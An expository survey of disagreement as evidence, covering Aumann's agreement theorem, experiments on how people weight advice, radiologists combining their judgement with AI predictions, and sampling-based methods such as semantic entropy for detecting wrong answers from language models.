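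Critics have mostly doubted that people share a common prior. Aaronson thinks different priors are harder to defend than they seem. If two people have different priors because they had different teachers, they can go back to the priors they had before that teaching and treat what they learned as evidence. If the difference is somehow in their genes, each of them has to ask why she should trust an opinion she would not have had with different genes. This argument doesn't show that people actually have the same prior.

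Lederman thinks people overlook four of the other assumptions, all about what is common knowledge between the two people: which prior they share, that both update by conditionalisation, that anyone who knows something also knows that she knows it, and that both update only on truths. He constructs examples in which people have a common prior and know each other's credences but still disagree because one of these conditions fails.

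One of Lederman's examples also uses six equally likely states, like the rolls of a die. Evens learns only whether the number is in the pair 1–2, 3–4 or 5–6, so her credence that it is even is always 1/2. Odds learns only whether it is between 1 and 3 or between 4 and 6. If it is between 1 and 3, he shares Evens's prior, and his credence is 1/3. If it is between 4 and 6, he has a different prior that makes 5 four times as likely as any other number, and his credence is still 1/3. Both credences are therefore common knowledge. If the number is 1, Evens and Odds have the same prior and have both updated correctly, yet her credence is 1/2 and his is 1/3. Each knows that they share a prior, but Odds doesn't know whether Evens knows this, because he thinks the number might be 3, in which case she couldn't rule out 4. In another of his examples, two people commonly know that they share a prior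 but not which one it is, and they still disagree.

In his simplest example, Yes is certain that a claim is true, and she is right. Maybe thinks that Yes would be equally certain if the claim were false, so he learns nothing from her certainty and remains undecided. They have the same prior and neither has a false belief, but their opinions still differ because Maybe allows that Yes could be mistaken.

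These examples matter for the dispute over the uniqueness thesis, the view that only one credence is rational given the evidence. That thesis seems to give all rational people the same prior, so Aumann's theorem seems to imply that rational people never knowingly disagree. Yet scientists and jurors who have heard each other out often knowingly disagree without seeming irrational. Lederman replies that a defender of uniqueness can allow for such disagreements, because people seldom have all the common knowledge the theorem requires. Ferguson and Giesecke could each know exactly what the other thought about the pandemic, and even have started from the same prior, without being sure that the other had interpreted the early data correctly.

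## Experiments with people: using dissent, and whether it tracks error

Ideal reasoners like those in Aumann's theorem can exchange credences until they agree. Psychologists usually study a shorter exchange, in which a person gives an estimate, sees someone else's and may revise her own once. Experimenters can measure how far people move and, because most of the questions have known answers, whether moving further would have made them more accurate.

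### Moving towards someone else's estimate

Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 students for the dates of fifteen historical events. A computer then showed them each question again, with their own answer and that of an "adviser", which it had drawn at random from 50 answers by earlier students. One question was when the Suez Canal opened. Suppose a student first says 1905, sees that her adviser said 1830, and settles on 1885. She has moved 20 of the 75 years that separate the two answers, so her weight of advice is 20/75, or about 0.27. In general:

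weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate)/(advice − first estimate)

Someone who ignores the advice has a weight of 0, someone who adopts it has 1, and someone who moves halfway towards it has 0.5.

The average weight in the experiment was also 0.27, and 28 of the 30 students averaged less than 0.5. The students earned a small bonus for every final answer that was more accurate than average, so they had a reason to use the advice well. The advisers were roughly their peers, with answers that were wrong by about 50 years on average, compared with about 56 for the students' first answers. Students who knew more history gave the advice less weight (0.20) than those who knew less (0.33).

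Earlier experiments in *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) found that people discount advice in favour of their own opinions. Participants also formed views of their advisers quickly, and an adviser could lose a good reputation more easily than gain one. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets from 17,296 people. On average, people moved 48% of the way towards an adviser whom the experimenters had made sound good, 37% towards one they had described neutrally and still 32% towards one they had made sound poor. Age, gender and culture made no detectable difference.

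These averages can hide what individuals do. Soll and Larrick (2009) note that people tend either to choose one of the two estimates or average them. A mean weight of 0.3 could come from people who always move 30% of the way, or from people who ignore the advice seven times out of ten and adopt it completely the other three. Yaniv's results look more like the second pattern. The weight was 0.3 or less in 58% of cases, 0.7 or more in 22%, and between those values in only 20%.

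People also give less weight to advice that is far from their own view. In Yaniv's second experiment, with 48 students, the more knowledgeable half gave a weight of 0.33 to advice close to their own answer, 0.27 to advice at a medium distance and 0.17 to distant advice. The less knowledgeable half showed no such pattern. Discounting distant advice resembles the diner's reaction to the absurd answer of $450, but a student who disagrees with her adviser by 90 years may have no independent way of telling which of them is wrong.

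### What favouring yourself costs

Even a little attention to advice makes answers much more accurate. In Yaniv's first experiment, the students' average error fell from 56 years to 45 after they saw the advice. The Suez Canal opened in 1869, so the answers of 1905 and 1830 are wrong by 36 and 39 years, but their average is wrong by less than two. Averaging works well here because the two answers are on opposite sides of the truth. If both had been too late, the error of their average would have equalled the average of their errors. So over many questions, averaging is never worse than picking one answer at random, and usually better.

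Soll and Larrick's model compares averaging two people's estimates with choosing the better one. Which works better depends on how likely you are to recognise the more accurate person, how much more accurate that person is, and how much the two people's errors overlap. To their surprise, averaging was generally more effective. To do better by choosing, you usually need to know which person is more accurate, and that person must be much more accurate than the other.

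Yaniv used the true dates to calculate the best weight for each answer, and these averaged 0.44. But raising every student's weight by the average shortfall of 0.17 would have reduced the errors by only another 3 to 6%, which was not statistically significant. To see why, suppose two people's errors are independent and equally variable. If you give the other person's estimate a weight of *w*, the variance of your error is *w*² + (1 − *w*)² times what it was before. This is 1 if you ignore the other person, about 0.61 at a weight of 0.27 and 0.5 at equal weight. A weight of 0.27 therefore achieves nearly four-fifths of the possible reduction in variance.

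Favouring your own opinion sacrifices much more accuracy when you have many advisers. Yaniv et al. (2012) report that people give others' opinions about the same total weight whether they see two, four or eight of them. If you give eight independent peers a total weight of 0.3 and keep 0.7 for yourself, the variance of your error is about 0.50 times that of your first estimate. If you gave all nine opinions equal weight, it would be 0.11 times.

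### Is it a mistake to favour yourself?

People would have been more accurate if they had given peers more weight, but this doesn't directly support the equal weight view, because that view is about credences and the weight of advice measures changes in an estimate. A student could still think that 1905 is the most likely single year and answer 1885 to avoid a large error.

More accurate answers also don't show that a policy was more reasonable given what people knew. In Yaniv's third experiment, a computer generated the advice by adding 15 to 75 years to each participant's own answer, or subtracting them, so half the advice pointed away from the truth. The participants gave it much the same weight as before, but their average error barely changed, from 66 years to 63. It would be harsh to call them irrational, because they had no reason to doubt that the advice was genuine. Conversely, a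 person who distrusts advice in a laboratory may have good reasons for the habit. The thesis chapter *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* makes this point about discounting in general. Participants would earn more if they took more advice, but in everyday life trusting people too much can do serious harm.

Favouring your own judgement is harder to defend when you know how good the adviser is. Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, ran two experiments in which 89 people in total judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. After each judgement, participants saw the answer and confidence of one of seven artificial advisers, then gave a final answer. One adviser, called Alter Ego, was nearly a perfect peer, because it matched the participant's accuracy and average confidence, and its confidence was as good a guide to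 whether it was right as the participant's was. In the second experiment, participants also received descriptions of their own and each adviser's performance.

Zonca and colleagues calculated the best final answer on every trial, using only the information the participant had. Participants relied more on better advisers, and this generally made them more accurate. But they still gave too much weight to their own judgements and confidence, even after reading the descriptions. So not knowing who is a peer can't fully explain the bias, and a general fear of deception is a weak justification for it when the adviser is a program with a known record.

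Yaniv explains the preference by people's access to their own reasons, which they can inspect, while an adviser's reasons are hidden from them. *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* tested this explanation and the rival one, that people simply think too highly of themselves, and found both inadequate. People often ignored advice when they revised their own estimates, as the diner does, but averaged when they combined two other people's, as the waiter does. They did the waiter's task better, although both groups had received the same feedback about accuracy. This suggests that a diner who feels sure of $43 should ask herself what she would think if she had overheard two strangers disagreeing about the bill, though it doesn't refute philosophers like Enoch, who think that the first-person standpoint matters for what we should believe.

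### Radiologists and a machine that saw the same X-ray

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied radiologists who could get a second opinion from an AI system. They paid teleradiology companies and worked with a Vietnamese hospital group to recruit 227 professional radiologists, who read chest X-rays from past patients. The radiologists saw each X-ray with the patient's clinical history, the AI system's predictions, both or neither. The system was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and gave a probability for each condition, but it had no access to the clinical history.

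Because most chest conditions have no definitive test, Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists. If the five shared a mistake, a radiologist who avoided it would count as wrong. The main results held under several other standards, though these also relied on doctors' opinions. Measured against the specialists' average opinion, the system had an AUROC of 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists.

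Most of the radiologists would therefore have done better by copying the system. Seeing its predictions shrank the average gap between their probabilities and the system's by 18%, but made them no more accurate on average. The predictions improved their accuracy when the system was confident that a condition was absent and reduced it when the system was uncertain, and the two effects cancelled out. The clinical history did make the radiologists slightly more accurate, so it gave them useful information that the system lacked.

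To find out what had gone wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared the probabilities that radiologists gave for the same patients with and without the AI predictions. They fitted a formula in which each source of evidence has a weight:

log(final odds) = 0.88 × log(own odds) + 0.26 × log(likelihood ratio of the AI prediction)

A reasoner who followed Bayes' rule would have both weights equal to 1. Suppose a radiologist puts the odds that a condition is present at 4 to 1, a probability of 0.8, and the AI prediction is equally strong evidence against it. If the two sources are independent, her probability should fall to 0.5. With the estimated weights, it falls only to about 0.70.

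Giving the AI too little weight would have moved radiologists in the right direction but not far enough, so it can't explain why the AI's predictions sometimes did harm. The radiologists also made the mistake of treating the prediction as independent of what they had already seen in the X-ray. Suppose 10% of patients have some condition, and the system gives this patient a probability of 30%. Taken alone, that prediction is evidence for the condition. But if the radiologist has already noticed a shadow on the image, and the system usually gives about 60% to images with such a shadow, the prediction should make her less confident. If she forgets that the prediction already reflects the shadow, she counts the shadow twice and becomes more confident. Consistent with this, when the system's prediction was between 20% and 60%, the radiologists on average raised their probabilities when they should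 have lowered them.

Agarwal and colleagues had not registered this analysis in advance, and it selects the best of three models, so the exact weights should be treated with some caution. The radiologists also varied, and 48% of them improved with the AI's help. Still, a model in which radiologists made both mistakes fitted the data much better than models in which they allowed for the overlap. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes.

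People may misjudge each other's agreement in the same way. Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky (2009) argue in *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision* that people undervalue independent opinions when these conflict, but are somewhat reassured by opinions that agree only because they depend on one another. This can make people more confident in less accurate judgements.

### Asking the same person twice

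If people's opinions overlap because they have seen the same evidence, one person's opinions on two occasions should overlap even more. The psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people eight general-knowledge questions and then, without warning, asked for a second, different guess at each answer. Some people guessed again immediately and others three weeks later. *Measuring the crowd within again*, which reports a replication of the experiment, explains that in the original, the average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than a single guess, and the improvement was larger after three weeks. Vul and Pashler estimated that guessing again immediately was worth about a tenth as much as asking another person, and guessing again after three weeks about a third as much.

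Later researchers have tried to make second guesses more useful. In *On an effective and efficient method for exploiting the wisdom of the inner crowd*, people made their second estimate from another person's perspective. Averaging their two estimates improved accuracy for 93 of 150 participants in one experiment and 24 of 28 in another, but it didn't beat averaging two people's estimates. According to *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*, other studies have also typically found that asking a random person helps more than asking yourself again. The effective number of sources explains why. If the errors in your two guesses have a correlation of 0.9, the guesses are worth only about 1.05 independent ones.

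These experiments measure what people gain by averaging. They don't directly show whether a large gap between someone's guesses means she is likely to be wrong. If her two guesses at a date are 40 years apart, at least one of them is wrong by 20 years or more. If both are 1905, she may know the date or have made the same mistake twice.

### Confidence in the popular answer

The psychologist Asher Koriat studied this problem with questions that have two possible answers. He found that people are more confident when they choose the answer that most other people choose, whether or not it is right. On most questions the popular answer is right, so confidence is a good guide to accuracy. But on questions that mislead most people, those who give the wrong answer tend to be more confident than those who give the right one.

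Koriat's explanation is that people answer by calling to mind a few considerations from a stock they largely share with others, and feel confident if these mostly point the same way. Suppose the question is whether Sydney or Canberra is the capital of Australia, and 70% of the considerations in the stock favour Sydney. Each person thinks of three at random and goes with the majority. About 78% of people will say Sydney, and for 44% of them all three considerations will favour that answer. Among those who correctly say Canberra, all three will favour it for only about 13%. So the people who are wrong will feel surer on average, although everyone has reasoned in the same way.

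The same process can mislead two people who compare their confidence. Koriat found that taking the answer of the more confident of two people improved accuracy on ordinary questions but reduced it on misleading ones. A diner who defers to her friend because he sounds surer is therefore following a rule that works for most bills but not for those that people tend to get wrong, and she can't tell from his confidence which kind of bill this is.

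Agreement with others can also help to identify people who are usually right, even before anyone knows the right answers. Ralf Kurvers and colleagues measured how often each person's decisions matched those of others in medical diagnosis, geopolitical forecasting and other areas. People who agreed with the others more often also tended to be more accurate.

The method should work only where people are usually right, because only there is agreement a sign of skill. Suppose one person answers yes-or-no questions correctly with probability *a*, another does so with probability *g*, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability *ag* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *g*). If *g* is 0.7, someone who is right 60% of the time will agree with the other person on 54% of questions, and someone who is right 90% of the time will agree on 66%. If *g* is only 0.4,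 the better judge will agree on 42% of questions and the worse judge on 48%. Even where people are usually right, someone who copies the majority will look skilled without knowing anything.

This method partly answers King's complaint about missing track records, though not in philosophy, where nobody can check whether most people are usually right. Even among doctors, it identifies only who is reliable in general, and can't show that a usually reliable doctor is wrong to dissent about a particular patient.

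### Forecasters who agree and are still unsure

Economists often treat disagreement among forecasters as a measure of uncertainty. In 1987, Victor Zarnowitz and Louis Lambros tested this with a survey in which American forecasters gave a single figure for inflation and the probabilities that inflation would fall within various ranges. This let them compare the spread of the single figures with how unsure each forecaster was. The spread tended to understate the uncertainty that the forecasters reported.

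Suppose five forecasters predict inflation of 1.9%, 2%, 2%, 2% and 2.1%. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, is only 0.06 percentage points. But each forecaster may think her own figure could easily be wrong by a point or more. If each gives her forecast a standard deviation of 1 point, the average of their individual variances is 1, while the variance between the five forecasts is 0.004. Pooling their probability distributions gives a total variance of 1.004, the sum of the two, so disagreement accounts for less than half a per cent of the total.

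Zarnowitz and Lambros compared disagreement among forecasters with the uncertainty they reported, not with their actual errors. Forecasters who are all overconfident may be even less accurate than their stated probabilities suggest. But the comparison still shows that forecasters whose predictions are close together may be unsure of them.

Kajal Lahiri and Xuguang Sheng later divided the uncertainty of a forecast into the disagreement among forecasters and the variability those forecasters expect from future shocks that would affect all their forecasts alike. Disagreement is therefore a more reliable measure of uncertainty when the economy is stable, and it can be a poor one when large common shocks are likely. If all the forecasters assume that oil prices will stay the same, a war that doubles those prices could make them all wrong in the same direction.

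## Repeated samples of one model: measuring their disagreement

When Vul and Pashler asked people for a second guess, those people could remember their first. A language model can answer the same question any number of times in separate conversations without any answer affecting the next, so it is easy to measure how much its answers vary. It is harder to say how well this variation reveals wrong answers, because results differ a good deal between models and tasks.

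### From ten answers to one score

Suppose a program asks a model ten times when the Suez Canal opened, keeping the prompt and temperature fixed. Six answers are 1869, three are 1859 (the year work on the canal began) and one is 1896. The program groups answers that have the same meaning and computes a disagreement score from the sizes of the groups. If the score exceeds a threshold, the program abstains. Otherwise it gives the user the most common answer, 1869.

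The simplest score is the agreement rate, the share of samples that give the most common answer. Here it is 0.6. The score grew out of self-consistency, a method for making models more accurate that Xuezhi Wang and colleagues described in 2022. They had models write out several lines of reasoning for each problem and then took the most common final answer. Later researchers used the agreement rate as a measure of confidence.

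Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023. It also takes account of how the minority answers are spread. If *p* is a group's share of the samples, and the sum runs over all the groups:

semantic entropy = −Σ *p* ln *p*

For the canal, this is −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.3 ln 0.3 − 0.1 ln 0.1, or about 0.90 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Other ways of dividing ten answers show how the two scores differ.

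| Sizes of the groups | Agreement rate | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 6, 4 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 0.6 | 0.90 |
| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.6 | 1.23 |
| ten groups of 1 | 0.1 | 2.30 |

Both scores compare the answers only with each other, so ten answers of 1859 would give the same agreement rate (1) and entropy (0) as ten answers of 1869.

Years are easy to group, but grouping sentences requires a test of whether they mean the same thing. Usually, two sentences count as the same answer if each entails the other. "It's Paris" and "France's capital is Paris" entail each other as answers to the same question, so they belong in one group. A second language model, or a smaller program built to detect entailment, makes these judgements. Some versions of semantic entropy weight each answer by the probability the model assigned to it. The version in the table only counts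 answers, so it also works when a company doesn't reveal its model's probabilities.

The best-known test of the method is *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024). They tried to detect what they call confabulations, wrong answers that are also arbitrary because they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy from ten samples had an average AUROC of 0.79. Entropy that ignored meaning scored 0.69, as did a classifier that used the model's internal states. The probability the model gave to the word "True" when asked whether its answer was right scored 0.70. The models came from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral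 families, which are now old. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the method doesn't help with errors that a model makes consistently.

### What more samples buy

If ten samples give an agreement rate of 0.6, its standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) is about √(0.6 × 0.4/10), or 0.15. A hundred samples would reduce this to about 0.05.

Small samples also tend to make a model look more consistent than it is. If a model is evenly split between two answers, its true agreement rate is 0.5, but in ten samples the more common answer appears about 6.2 times on average. Entropy calculated from ten samples similarly tends to be too low, because the samples can miss rarer answers. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, tested five open models on four sets of questions and found that ten samples gave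 a lower entropy, on average, than the hundred samples they used as their standard.

Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from a small catch. One solution is to count the species they caught only once, because many such species suggest that they missed others. In the canal example, one answer out of ten occurred only once, so the chance that an eleventh answer would be new is roughly one in ten. *SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) develops a more elaborate correction of this kind. In simulations with more possible answers than samples, the correction had less than half the error of the usual formula for six of the eight kinds of distribution they tried. It also improved the detection of wrong answers from real language models, though by a smaller margin. McCabe and Huang suggest that this is partly because a detector only needs to rank the questions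 correctly, which it can do even if its entropies are all somewhat too low.

Even an exact estimate of how often a model gives each answer doesn't show whether the most common answer is true. A thousand samples could establish that a model answers 1859 about 90% of the time when the correct year is 1869.

Better estimates of the agreement rate can still help separate right answers from wrong ones when a model is less consistent on the questions it gets wrong. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) tested three open models that write out long reasoning before they answer. On mathematics, the AUROC of the agreement rate rose from 0.71 with two samples to 0.79 with eight. With two samples, the agreement rate can only be 1 or 0.5, which is a very coarse measure. But as the number of samples grows, the AUROC approaches the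 value it would have if the model's true agreement rate were used, and this value may be far below 1.

### Agreement against other signs of confidence

The three main alternatives to sampling are asking the model how confident it is, reading the probabilities it assigned to its tokens, and training a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal states whether an answer is right.

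Del and colleagues compared the agreement rate with stated confidence on 17 tasks. When they drew several samples, they averaged the stated confidence of those that gave the most common answer. They also tried a combined score, the unweighted average of this confidence and the agreement rate. The table gives the average AUROC for each group of tasks.

| Score | Mathematics | Science and related subjects | Humanities and other subjects |
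|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 1 sample | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence, 8 samples | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement rate, 8 samples | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Combined, 2 samples | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Combined, 8 samples | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

A score combining stated confidence and agreement did better with two samples than either measure alone did with eight. Del and colleagues found that the two measures ranked the questions rather differently when there were few samples, and more similarly as the number grew. This explains why combining them helped so much when samples were few. A model may give the same answer twice but state low confidence in it, or state high confidence in two different answers.

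Stated confidence did better than agreement on average but not on every task. With eight samples, agreement was clearly better on law (0.67 against 0.59) and on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition (0.90 against 0.82), though there were only 60 of these. It was also slightly better on physics and engineering. One of the three models could reason at length or briefly, and agreement was less informative when that model reasoned at length. This may be because a model that tries and rejects several solutions before answering has already removed some of the variation that repeated sampling would have revealed.

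Stated confidence can be nearly useless in smaller models. In *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.2 3B, a model with three billion parameters. On school mathematics problems, its stated confidence averaged 98.8%, but it was right 65% of the time. Its stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.55.

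*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports a negative result from training Gemma 3 4B, another small model, to state a confidence that reflects its results over ten samples. Before that training, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.55, compared with 0.70 for the uncertainty in its token probabilities and 0.81 for a probe. But a probe needs access to the model's internal states and answers already marked right or wrong. Farquhar and colleagues also found that their own classifier did worse on kinds of question absent from its training data.

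The evidence is mixed on whether disagreement between samples is a better signal than token probabilities. Hobelsberger and colleagues measured the similarity of five sampled answers, which gave an AUROC of 0.76 on questions about a passage and 0.79 on trivia. The probability of a single answer did better, with 0.84 on both. The comparison is slightly uneven, because the trivia answers were right 51% of the time in the sampling test and 61% in the probability test. *Sample Transform Cost-Based Training-Free Hallucination Detector for Large Language Models* (Ding, Hu and Fan, 2026) reports the opposite result with five open models on four tasks. Semantic entropy averaged 0.70 and a measure based on token probabilities averaged 0.62. The paper's own method, which compares the model's internal states across ten samples, averaged about 0.73.

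The length of the answers may explain part of this difference. There are few ways to write "Portugal", so the probability of the wording is close to the probability of the meaning. A full sentence may have a low probability only because the model could have phrased it in many other ways.

The results for semantic entropy alone also vary widely. Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, report AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.77 for two models on Chinese and English questions. On questions where all the samples fell into one group, the AUROC was necessarily 0.5, because every such question gets a score of 0. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) gives 0.77 for Llama 3.2 1B on one benchmark and 0.54 on another, where nearly all its answers were wrong. Most of these models are small by current standards, so the figures may not apply to the largest commercial systems.

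### Long answers and long tasks

A long answer contains many claims, and two long answers may agree on some and differ on others. They may also differ only because one describes a person's family and the other her career. Farquhar and colleagues therefore checked one claim at a time. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who had little written about them online, and extracted 150 claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, such as where the person was born, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The claim's score was the entropy of those answers and the original claim, averaged over the questions. This method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true.

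Other results on long texts are weaker. In Ding and colleagues' experiments, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.66 on summaries of news articles. *Reverse Probing* (2026) applies the method to summaries of clinical notes by having a model explain each sentence ten times and computing the entropy of the explanations. The scores, apparently also AUROCs, were between 0.54 and 0.64. Explaining a sentence is also different from checking it, so a model could give ten matching explanations of "the patient stopped taking aspirin" when the notes record that she started.

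For an agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a search engine, even perfectly calibrated confidence in each step doesn't determine how likely the whole task is to succeed. Suppose a task takes ten steps, each is right 95% of the time, and all ten must be right. The agent succeeds 60% of the time if errors are independent, 95% if they always occur together in the same runs, and only 50% if no run has more than one. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* and show that errors in real runs of up to 50 steps are related. The agents' stated confidence didn't consistently do better than a simple baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all the steps also hid overconfidence that appeared late in the runs.

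Sampling a whole run ten times takes ten times as much computation, and the program can't safely repeat steps such as sending a payment. The runs may also reach the same result by different routes, so comparing them step by step would exaggerate their disagreement. And if all ten runs consult the same outdated database, their agreement is little evidence that the database is right.

### Deciding when to abstain

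Plotting the error rate against the share of questions answered shows how much a model would lower its error rate by abstaining on the questions it is most uncertain about. To draw the curve, one sorts the questions from least to most uncertain and calculates the error rate among the first 10%, the first 20% and so on. If the uncertainty score is useful, the curve starts low and rises to the model's overall error rate when it answers everything, whereas a useless score gives a roughly flat line. The area under the curve is the average error rate over all these shares, so a smaller area is better.

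This area and a correlation can favour different scores. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares several scores for GPT-4.1-mini on 50 difficult science questions. The agreement rate had a higher rank correlation with being right than stated confidence did (0.31 against 0.21), but stated confidence had the smaller, and so better, area (0.30 against 0.44). A wrong answer with a very high score affects every point on the curve, so a few unanimous mistakes can make the area much larger. With only 50 questions, all these differences could be due to chance.

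The earlier example with points for right and wrong answers generalises. If an error costs *E* and an abstention costs *A*, answering is better than abstaining when the probability *p* of being right is above 1 − *A*/*E*. For example, if a mistake costs a firm £50 and passing the question to an employee costs £5, the program should answer only when *p* is above 0.9.

Because an agreement rate of 0.9 doesn't mean that *p* is 0.9, the firm first has to test the model on questions with known answers. If unanimous answers are right 94% of the time and answers given by nine samples out of ten are right 86% of the time, the program should accept only unanimous answers. If even unanimous answers are right only 85% of the time, no threshold on the agreement rate is high enough, and an employee should handle all the questions.

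Hobelsberger and colleagues combined token probability with agreement among ten samples, rescaled the result to run from 0 to 1, and kept only answers that scored above 0.8. The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, shows how many times as bad as an abstention an error must be before using this threshold is better than answering every question.

| Task | Right when answering everything | Share answered | Right among those answered | Break-even cost of an error |
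|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions | 79% | 33% | 91% | 3.7 |
| Questions about a passage | 89% | 72% | 96% | 3.4 |
| Trivia | 61% | 53% | 87% | 1.5 |
| School mathematics | 68% | 39% | 89% | 2.2 |

On the 500 trivia questions, the threshold of 0.8 prevented 162 errors but withheld 74 right answers. It did worse on the yes-or-no questions, where it prevented 90 errors and withheld 246 right answers. The same threshold left quite different error rates on the four tasks, so a firm would have to choose a separate threshold for each kind of question.

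### Temperature, grouping and cost

A threshold chosen at one temperature may not work at another, because lowering the temperature makes the samples agree more. Very low temperatures hide differences between questions, and very high ones add variation that has little to do with what the model knows. Ding and colleagues found that their method worked best at temperatures of about 0.3 to 0.7. Hobelsberger and colleagues found that the best temperature depended on the task.

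Grouping can separate answers that agree or combine answers that disagree. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Two of the samples gave 1 October 1998 and one gave 1998. The full date entails the year, but not vice versa, so the program put them in different groups and counted a harmless difference in detail as uncertainty. A looser test would avoid this mistake but might put KRAS G12C and KRAS G12D in the same group and hide a real disagreement.

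Ten samples also take about ten times as much computation to generate as one, and grouping them takes further work. Ten answers form 45 pairs, so testing entailment in both directions takes up to 90 comparisons. In McCabe and Huang's experiments, the models ran for 30 to 35 hours on graphics processors, and grouping the answers then took about three days on an ordinary processor. Short numerical or multiple-choice answers avoid most of the grouping work, because a program can compare them directly.

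Other methods need less computation. Hobelsberger and colleagues asked the model for five answers in a single request, and on most tasks this worked nearly as well as five separate requests. A probe trained to predict semantic entropy from the model's internal states needs only one answer. On the clinical summaries in *Reverse Probing*, such probes scored from 0.41 to 0.72. For models that reason at length, where one sample can run to tens of thousands of tokens, the results of Del and colleagues favour drawing two samples and asking for the model's confidence each time.

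## Wrong answers on which a model's samples agree

Drawing more samples can't expose a mistake that a model makes every time. If all ten samples give 1859 as the year the Suez Canal opened, a program that abstains only when samples disagree will pass the wrong date on to the user. Several audits from 2025 and 2026 suggest that models repeat their mistakes quite often, especially on hard questions.

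### Errors that survive fifteen more samples

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, looked for self-consistent errors in answers to science and trivia questions. They took the answer a model gives at a temperature of zero, then drew fifteen more samples at 0.5. If the first answer was wrong and the other fifteen all meant the same thing, they counted it as a self-consistent error. This test is strict, because a model that gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time will give it in all fifteen samples only 46% of the time. The errors that fail the test therefore include many that are nearly consistent.

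They then tested how well various methods detect each kind of error in four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Mistral families. For Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 on inconsistent errors and 0.46 on self-consistent ones. The averages over all four models and both sets of questions, calculated from their figures, are also 0.88 and 0.46.

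| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Model's probability that its answer is true | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Probe, tested on a different set of questions | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Probe, tested on the same set of questions | 0.91 | 0.81 |

The result for semantic entropy follows partly from how Tan and colleagues defined these errors. They selected wrong answers on which all the samples agreed, so the entropy is close to zero. Some right answers vary a little more, which makes the wrong answers look slightly more certain and pushes the AUROC below 0.5. The other rows are more informative because those methods examine a single answer instead of comparing samples. They also did worse on self-consistent errors, so a model's repeated mistakes look more like its right answers than its other mistakes do,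 even in its token probabilities and internal states.

Larger models don't seem to avoid the problem. In nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, Tan and colleagues found that inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Suppose a small model makes 100 self-consistent errors and 300 others, and a larger one makes 100 of each. The larger model makes fewer errors, but sampling can't detect half of them, compared with a quarter for the small model.

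These figures don't show how often a unanimous answer is wrong, which also depends on how many unanimous answers are right. Ma and colleagues report that in some sets of questions, when all the samples had the same meaning, the answer was wrong nearly half the time.

### High agreement on hard questions

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* audits three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on problems from the AIME mathematics competition and on *GPQA Diamond*, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Fifty-three students on a graduate computer science course collected the data. They wrote their own prompts and drew fifty samples for each question they were assigned, 265,000 in all.

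In every comparison, the most common answer was more likely to be right when agreement was higher, but the rank correlations were only 0.20 to 0.59. These are a little better than they look, because the highest possible correlation is below 1 when answers are scored as right or wrong. If half the answers are right, it is about 0.87, even if every right answer has higher agreement than every wrong one.

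The table gives some of the results on GPQA. The last two columns concern cases in which at least 80% of a student's samples agreed.

| Model | Average agreement rate | Most common answer right | Correlation | Cases with at least 80% agreement | Wrong among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.76 | 40% | 0.21 | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.82 | 52% | 0.35 | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, written reasoning | 0.79 | 58% | 0.38 | 59% | 28% |
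| GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 48% | 0.20 | 77% | 48% |

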